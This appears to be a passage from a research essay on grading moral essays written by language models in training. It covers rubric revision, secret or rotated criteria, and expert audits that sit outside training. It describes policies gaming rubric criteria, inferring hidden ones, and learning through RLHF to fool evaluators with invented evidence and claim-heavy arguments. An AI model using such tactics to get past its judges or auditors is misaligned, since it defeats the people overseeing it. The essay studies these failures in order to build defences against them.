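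A model also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, an answer can satisfy "considers the patient's location" by noting that medical guidelines differ between regions, but that isn't enough to satisfy "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon warn that revisions based on the policy's answers can drift toward rewarding whatever the policy already does. They therefore accept new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers, and if a separate review finds that it preserves the original requirement.

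A 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 for accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions after ordinary training and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary training, so the revisions seem to have produced the gain. But a different training algorithm reached 13.3 without MetaRubric. For an 8-billion-parameter model, MetaRubric beat that algorithm by 0.6 points. Each result comes from one run.

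A new policy trained on the finished rubric from the start scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model. Fan and Yoon think the sequence of revisions mattered because each version addressed the errors the policy was making at the time. This complicates the inspectability claim, since reading the final rubric wouldn't show what the policy had been rewarded for. A developer who revises criteria should keep every version, with the reason for each change.

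### What revisions inherit from the judge

Revisions can fix only the faults that some judge notices. Rezaei and colleagues have a model compare two answers and tell it to base every new criterion on one of them, not on its own knowledge. If the model compares essay A with essay B, it may add a criterion for explaining why equal claims call for equal chances, because only A does so. But if it compares two drafts like B, neither contains that explanation, and it may instead add a criterion for mentioning public trust, because only one draft does. A policy that writes only lists would then have one more thing to mention.

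Outside information helps with some omissions. Shao and colleagues found that fixed criteria led to an average score of 56.7 when written from search results and 55.6 when written without them. For moral essays, published philosophy could likewise supply objections that no draft has raised, though a judge would still have to decide whether an essay answers them.

Shao and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-8B, the policy's base model, as both the judge and the writer of criteria. The average benchmark score was 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Revision can therefore raise benchmark scores without a stronger model. But they didn't test whether the small model overlooked faults it shared with the policy. They also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

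MetaRubric's reference panel is a better safeguard, but its members can all make the same error. If they all mistake a respectful tone for a good reply to an objection, rewording "answers the objection" as "engages fairly with the objection" could bring the judge into closer agreement with the panel while making the criterion easier to exploit. The developer should therefore also test each revision on the essays used to test the original criteria, and no model involved in the revisions should be able to change those essays.

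Chen and colleagues describe as progress a broader shift from criteria that people impose on a model to criteria that emerge from the model's own behavior during training. It may be progress for a research assistant that learns to find better sources, but in ethics, a standard that comes from the model's own behavior is a poor check on that behavior.

### When uncertainty makes people balance their effort

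*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for hiding criteria back at least to Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he recommended concealing which parts of a subject a civil service examination would test, so that candidates would have to learn all of it. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the formula behind its law school rankings, and some schools raised their scores by admitting fewer full-time students or by creating jobs for their own graduates.

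In the economists' model, an employee has two tasks and knows which is easier for them. The employer doesn't know this and wants both tasks done. If a public formula adds up the results at equal rates, the employee works only on the easier task. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the full rate β and which earns a lower rate *k*β, and reveal the outcome only after the work is done. If the employee puts efforts *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> into the tasks, the part of their pay that depends on effort is either

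$$\beta(e_1 + k e_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \beta(k e_1 + e_2)$$

The two amounts differ by β(1 − *k*)(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>), so equal effort on both tasks removes the risk. If β is 1 and *k* is 0, ten units of effort on one task earn either 10 or nothing, while five units on each task earn 5 for certain. An employee who dislikes risk has a reason to split effort between the tasks even if one is a little easier.

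The uncertainty makes wages risky, so the employer has to pay people more to accept them. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open formula is better if the employee has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if the employee hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. They find that hidden weights tend to work best when the employee only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

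A student writing an examination essay fits this model fairly well, but a policy in training does not. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward a higher average reward without penalizing risk, so the policy behaves much like an employee who doesn't mind risk. It also strongly favors one task, because mentioning considerations is far easier for it than supporting a conclusion. The theory therefore suggests that uncertainty about weights would do little to move a policy from writing essays like B to writing essays like A. If rotation does improve policies, it probably works in some other way, such as by slowing how quickly they learn tricks.

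The economists also restrict the employer to pay formulas that add up results, as additive scoring does. They note that a more complicated open formula could do better, but argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. But a rubric designer can openly require balance with a simple rule, such as a veto on essays whose premises don't support their conclusion.

### Can the criteria stay secret?

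In this model, the employee knows both formulas and the odds, and the employer hides only the result of the coin toss. A developer who keeps a rubric secret hides much more, but every score the developer releases reveals some of it.

On the invented lottery rubric, each presence criterion is worth 1 of 13 points, or about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge's scores for essays of equal merit vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a writer submitted 32 versions with a sentence about public trust and 32 without it, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.025, so an effect of 0.077 would be easy to see. Training produces far more scores than this, and the policy doesn't have to run a deliberate test. In the CHERRL experiments, policies found most of the undisclosed preferences within 500 steps. Rotating the criteria makes each score noisier, but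 averaging many scores still reveals them.

Models can also predict most moral criteria from the question alone. In *MoReBench*, even small models listed more than 80% of the experts' points by weight. The points they miss are probably often particulars, such as the expedition's grant, that an excellent essay could leave out. Secrecy may therefore protect the least useful criteria best. A good support criterion loses less of its value when the developer publishes it, because a writer who knows that the essay must answer the strongest objection without assuming the disputed premise still has to find such an answer, as long as the judge can recognize one.

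Secrecy lasts longer when graders release few scores. Examiners can keep the questions for a one-time exam hidden until exam day, and auditors can keep their criteria hidden as long as the audit results don't influence training.

### The cost of a hidden moral standard

Suppose a hospital takes advice on allocating drugs from a model trained on a secret rubric. If one criterion requires every answer to weigh at least two competing values, the model may have learned to treat every right as negotiable. Patients who believe that everyone has a right to an equal chance couldn't find this out, so they couldn't object to it. Similarly, a student who loses marks under a secret rubric for not mentioning dependents couldn't reply that the argument didn't need them.

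Secrecy also hides mistakes that outsiders could correct. Zhu and Lazar could challenge so many of the *MoReBench* criteria only because about half of the full set was public. They could not check the other half.

But publishing a standard can also hurt people. Ederer and colleagues cite research on public report cards for American hospitals, which found that the report cards encouraged providers to avoid sick patients and even made patients worse off. They also describe the view that courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to precise rules because vague standards are harder to game. Graders could apply a standard of this kind to moral essays, such as "The reasons given must support the conclusion." The public can read and dispute this standard, but it contains no phrase for a policy to copy.

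A holistic judge can apply such a standard, but publishing its instructions doesn't reveal its preferences about tone or opinion, which even the developer may not know. In this respect, every holistic judge has hidden criteria, and people affected by its verdicts have the same difficulty contesting them.

A developer can rotate criteria without keeping the rubric secret, by publishing all the criteria, their weights and the odds of dropping each one, and concealing only the selection for each training step. Final grades should still use the full list, as Yang and colleagues do in their tests, because a writer's grade shouldn't depend on which criteria happened to be drawn. If some test criteria have to stay secret while in use, the developer can publish them afterwards, together with the verdicts that relied on them.

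## Audits by experts outside the optimization

Rotation, revision and secrecy may not remove a fault that the training judge can't recognize, because another model usually checks the result. In medicine, criteria that physicians wrote and training never used exposed a decline of this kind. For moral arguments, the equivalent is a panel of philosophers and other trained readers who judge the policy's essays but never score them for training.

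Existing studies have tried the two halves of this plan separately. *MoReBench* had philosophers write criteria and grade answers, while the medical and scientific experiments trained policies. A developer who wants to combine them has to borrow from legal examining, statistics and research on persuasion.

### Setting up the audit

Suppose the developer saves the policy before training and at four later stages. Each saved version writes essays on the same questions, none of which were used in training. An expert then reads two essays on one question from different stages, in random order, without knowing the stages, the training scores or other experts' decisions.

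Both essays should answer the same question because this makes the comparison more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that, in six sets of machine translations, having people judge two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the measured difference by 16% to 181% on average.

Hiding the scores matters because graders drift toward a grade they have already seen, according to research that Nagl cites. Graders also tend to reward length and legal jargon, so the developer should set the same word limit for every stage. A separate sample without the limit would show how long the policy's essays have become. If the trained essays share some mannerism, experts may learn to spot them. To check whether the audit was blind, the developer should ask the experts at the end to guess which essays came from later stages.

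For each pair, the expert chooses a winner or declares a tie, names the weakest step in each argument and says what decided the verdict. A few planted essays test the experts, and these could include a strong essay with a necessary premise removed and a polished version of essay B. Some examination boards also mix in scripts with known scores to catch markers whose standards have shifted.

The panel should cover a wider range of moral outlooks than the policy does. *MoReBench* tested models on five moral theories and found them partial to Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. A panel of only utilitarians and Kantians might not notice that a policy handles every other approach badly.

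### When an expert rejects the conclusion

Experts should record their own view of the question separately from their verdict on the essay. They then judge whether the reasons, if true, would support the conclusion, whether the essay answers the best objection they know, and whether an informed person could accept the premises. Without the last test, an essay that derives the hospital lottery from the will of the gods, as revealed by dice, might still score well.

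According to Nagl, under German examination law examiners may not penalize an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of it. This rule is also useful for disputed premises. An expert who denies that all patients have equal claims can object to that premise of essay A once, but should then take it as given and ask whether equal chances follow from it, and whether the essay is consistent in limiting the lottery to patients with similar prospects.

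To check whether experts manage this, the developer can give them the same pairs of strong opposing essays used to test a model judge. If an opponent of lotteries prefers the essay against them in 14 of 20 pairs, the expert may be biased, but a fair expert would have about a 6% chance of preferring that side in 14 or more. Twenty pairs are too few to justify dismissing any one expert, though the same pattern across the whole panel would be a serious problem.

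### How much experts agree

Times Higher Education's *Judgment calls* describes an informal exercise in which different markers graded one first-year philosophy essay, on Descartes's arguments for separating mind and body, by their own departments' standards. According to Times Higher Education's *Here's a shock*, the marks ranged from a fail to a good upper second (upper second is the second-highest class in British universities), with most near the boundary between upper and lower second. The marker who failed the essay decided that the student had plagiarized a text, but considered the case borderline. Only one marker recognized the source.

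One essay is too few to measure reliability, and the magazine called the exercise unscientific. But the exercise shows why an audit needs reasons as well as marks, because that marker's discovery would have appeared in an average only as a slightly lower grade.

There are better figures on grader agreement for law. Fifteen or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, using a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. Nagl also reports a reliability of .63 for single reviewers of German case solutions, close to the .58 for American law professors.

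Experts may find it easier to compare answers than to mark them. In JudgmentBench, another study that Nagl describes, practicing attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Their comparisons had a correlation of .91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only .15. However, the better answers were better in every respect, so comparing them was easier than choosing between two essays with different strengths.

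Averaging over graders makes a mark more reliable. If one grader has reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a single grader's reliability is .58, the formula gives .81 for three graders, .87 for five and .96 for 17. The last figure matches the one for the law professors.

The formula treats disagreement among experts as noise, but in ethics this disagreement may be the most important result of the audit. Suppose utilitarian experts prefer the trained policy's essay in 70 of 100 pairs, experts who put rights first prefer it in 30, and a third group prefers it in 50. The policy has learned to write essays that appeal more to utilitarians and less to experts who put rights first, but the average is 50%, the same as if training had changed nothing.

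The developer should therefore report the win rate for each group, the share of pairs on which the groups split, and the reasons on each side. The reasons show whether the experts disagree about what follows from the premises or about which premises are acceptable. In the study of Thai bar-exam essays, the examiners' chance-corrected agreement was .36 overall but .75 where the grading rules were explicit. A dispute over an inference may similarly be easier to settle than one over a premise.

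After voting independently, experts can read one another's reasons and vote again. The developer should keep both sets of votes. If utilitarians and Kantians agree that an essay skips a step, the criticism probably reflects more than a difference in moral outlook.

### What sixty essays and a hundred pairs can show

Let *p* be the share of essays with a certain fault, and *c* the chance that an expert notices it. The chance of finding the fault at least once in *n* randomly chosen essays is

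$$1 - (1 - pc)^n$$

| Essays with the fault | Chance an expert notices it | Chance that 60 essays reveal it | Essays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | 100% | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 26% | 598 |

The planted essays give an estimate of *c*. Sixty essays are enough to find a common, obvious fault, but a sample that size could easily miss a fault as rare as defending something monstrous once in a hundred answers. Some experts should also read a batch of essays from one stage together, to catch anything that recurs in all of them.

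Estimating win rates takes more data. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. Cutting that to 5 points takes about 385 pairs. If three experts read each of the 100 pairs and their verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of .5, the 300 verdicts carry only as much information as 150 independent ones.

The developer should decide before the first audit what result will stop training, because after a bad result it is easy to find reasons why the experts misread the essays. One possible rule is to stop if the newer essays win 41 or fewer of 100 pairs against essays from the previous stage. If the two stages are equally good, this rule wrongly stops training about 4% of the time. If the newer essays' true win rate has fallen to 40%, it stops training 62% of the time, and if the rate has fallen to 30%, almost always.

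The chance of a false alarm grows with each check, and five independent checks under this rule would produce at least one about 20% of the time. Lowering the limit to 38 wins reduces that to about 5%, but each check then has only a 38% chance of detecting a true win rate of 40%. Using 200 pairs and a limit of 83 wins keeps false alarms about as rare and raises the chance of detection to 69%.

Comparing a policy with the previous stage can miss a slow decline, so the rule should also cover comparisons with the untrained model. Both are needed because a policy can get worse late in training and still beat its starting point, as the weak judge's medical policy did on HealthBench.

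### How an audit becomes a target

If training stops because of an audit's results, the audit has influenced the choice of policy and is no longer fully held out. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists stopping conditions among the ways people overfit a holdout set, the data kept aside for testing. Each choice based on holdout results makes the final policy depend a little more on that particular data.

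Choosing the best of many versions has a larger effect. If a developer audits 20 equally good checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be on average 1.87 standard errors too high, assuming the errors are independent and roughly normal. With 100 pairs per checkpoint and a true win rate of 50%, the chosen checkpoint would appear to win 59% on average.

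As with the best of several drafts, testing the winning policy on new questions removes this exaggeration but not the influence of the judges' tastes on which policy won. The final audit therefore needs new experts as well as new questions, and its result should be used only to decide whether to release the policy.

Changing experts makes audits harder to compare. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, notes that a different group would give different numbers, and that an organization gradually loses access to its original evaluators. Having each new panel judge some of the old panel's pairs would show how far their standards differ.

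Dwork and colleagues found a way to reuse a holdout set safely by revealing less about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, checks whether a result on the training data also holds on the holdout data. The analyst learns only that it holds or, if it doesn't, gets the holdout result with random noise added. The number of results an analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that fail grows no faster than the square of its size.

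An essay audit can't reproduce this guarantee exactly, because experts have to read new essays each time. But the developers can receive only a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues show why short answers help. If a new test misleads with probability β on fresh data, then after *k* bits of earlier results it misleads with probability at most

$$2^k\beta$$

Twenty pass-or-fail results can form more than a million sequences, but if the project ends at the third failure, only 211 of those sequences leave it running. Reporting win rates to the nearest percentage point reveals far more, since two audits can then produce over 10,000 sequences of results.

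If the experts' reasons stay secret, developers lack information they need to fix the policy. One solution is to release the reasons only when a fault requires repair, and then treat those questions and experts as part of development. A different panel then takes over the audit with new questions.

### Why model auditors may share the judge's errors

If an expert spends 15 minutes on each pair, three experts need a total of 75 hours for 100 pairs. Replacing them with several models would be much cheaper, but it helps only if the models miss different faults.

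Suppose three auditors each miss a fault in 20% of the essays that have it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of those essays. If half of each auditor's misses have a shared cause, such as fluent prose, all three miss it in about 10%. Adding more auditors with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 10%.

Model judges probably share some weaknesses, since developers train them on similar text and often on one another's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that research on judge bias reports errors in the same directions across model families, but calls this only suggestive because its own experiments used a single family. The empty answers that also fooled GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' study are a clearer example.

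Having the right criteria doesn't necessarily make a model judge accurate. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model wrote three judgments for a public-procurement appeals board's examination. A model judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

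Using a model's rankings as the reference can also make a correction look like a mistake. Xu and colleagues corrected a judge's preference for length and tested it on answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The corrected judge identified 52% of GPT-4's top two answers, down from 58% before the correction. GPT-4 favors detail, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the correction removed a bias or a sound preference.

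### Combining expert and model verdicts

Model verdicts are still useful if experts measure how wrong they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of many model predictions and subtract the average error found on a smaller, trusted sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

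For an essay audit, *f* is 1 if the model prefers the trained policy's essay and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is defined the same way for the expert. Experts judge *n* pairs, and the model judges those pairs and *N* others.

Suppose the model picks the trained essay in 70% of 2,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, the model picks the trained essay in 68 and the experts pick it in 48. The model's rate is 20 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

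| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 model verdicts | 70% | ±2.0 points |
| 100 expert verdicts | 48% | ±9.8 points |
| Both, with the full correction | 50% | ±10.2 points |
| Both, with the model verdicts given less weight | 49% | ±8.8 points |

The table assumes that the model and the experts disagree on 30 of the 100 pairs. At that rate, the full correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the model. Gao, Sicilia and Shi use a refinement that multiplies the model verdicts by a factor chosen to minimize the variance. Here the factor is about 0.45, and the last row shows the result.

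The narrow interval in the first row is the most dangerous result because it looks precise but is wrong. In translation experiments, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that supposed 95% intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that also used human marks came close to 95%.

They also show that the share of human marking saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and model verdicts, provided the model marks far more items than people do. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers. If the model and the people each chose either side half the time, the correlation would be 0.37 and the saving about 13%. At 90% agreement, the saving would be 64%, but nobody has shown that models agree with philosophers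 about moral essays 90% of the time.

The method assumes that the pairs experts judge come from the same population as the rest. A correction from one training stage may be wrong for the next, because the policy may have learned to exploit the model auditor. If the auditor's overestimate grows from 20 points to 30, the old correction leaves the estimate 10 points too high. Experts need to judge some pairs at every stage.

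The experts should also get a random selection of pairs, rather than only those on which the models disagree, because most versions of the method assume that earlier verdicts don't affect which pairs come next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to pairs chosen in response to earlier results. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the usual significance test could raise too many false alarms when few items had human marks, and they recommend a permutation test as a safer choice.

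### Whether experts can be misled

These corrections bring the estimate closer to what the experts would say, including their mistakes. A policy trained against a model might still learn to mislead people if the model learned to reward what sways them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards from a model fitted to human judgments. Evaluators who had no part in training then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

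With a reward model built for this task, the evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. They approved more answers, but the share of answers that were correct barely changed. The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments on false claims. In a similar programming test, evaluators who had ten minutes for each program misjudged 31.3% of programs before training and 45.7% afterwards.

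Keeping the evaluators out of training didn't protect them, because they shared weaknesses with the people whose judgments had shaped the reward. The time limit probably mattered too, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. An auditor with an hour to read a two-page essay is in a better position, but a missing moral premise may be harder to find than a false statement about a passage.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The experts in this study were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants, so the result doesn't show that a philosopher would misjudge an essay.

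The reasons for the advantage matter more to an audit. The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to writing messages at human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants also rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker than those of the unrestricted system.

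People therefore seem to mistake a large number of claims for a strong argument, which is how essay B gets its marks. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped somewhat, since the AI advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

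Experts who assess a fixed text have protections that these participants lacked, because they can reread it and their task is to find its weakest step rather than say whether they now agree. Before choosing a winner, each expert could reduce both essays to a list of premises and a conclusion, which would make it obvious that essay B's considerations don't lead to a conclusion. A word limit also keeps the policy from winning by writing more.

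The developer can test whether these protections still work as the policy changes. At each stage, an editor removes a necessary premise from some of the policy's sound essays and rewrites the surrounding text to hide the gap. The experts then read the altered essays mixed in with the others. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 gaps in essays from early in training but only 30 of 50 later. This drop is more than twice its standard error, so bad reasoning has probably become harder to detect in the policy's writing, and the experts' approval of the later essays is weaker evidence that those essays are sound.
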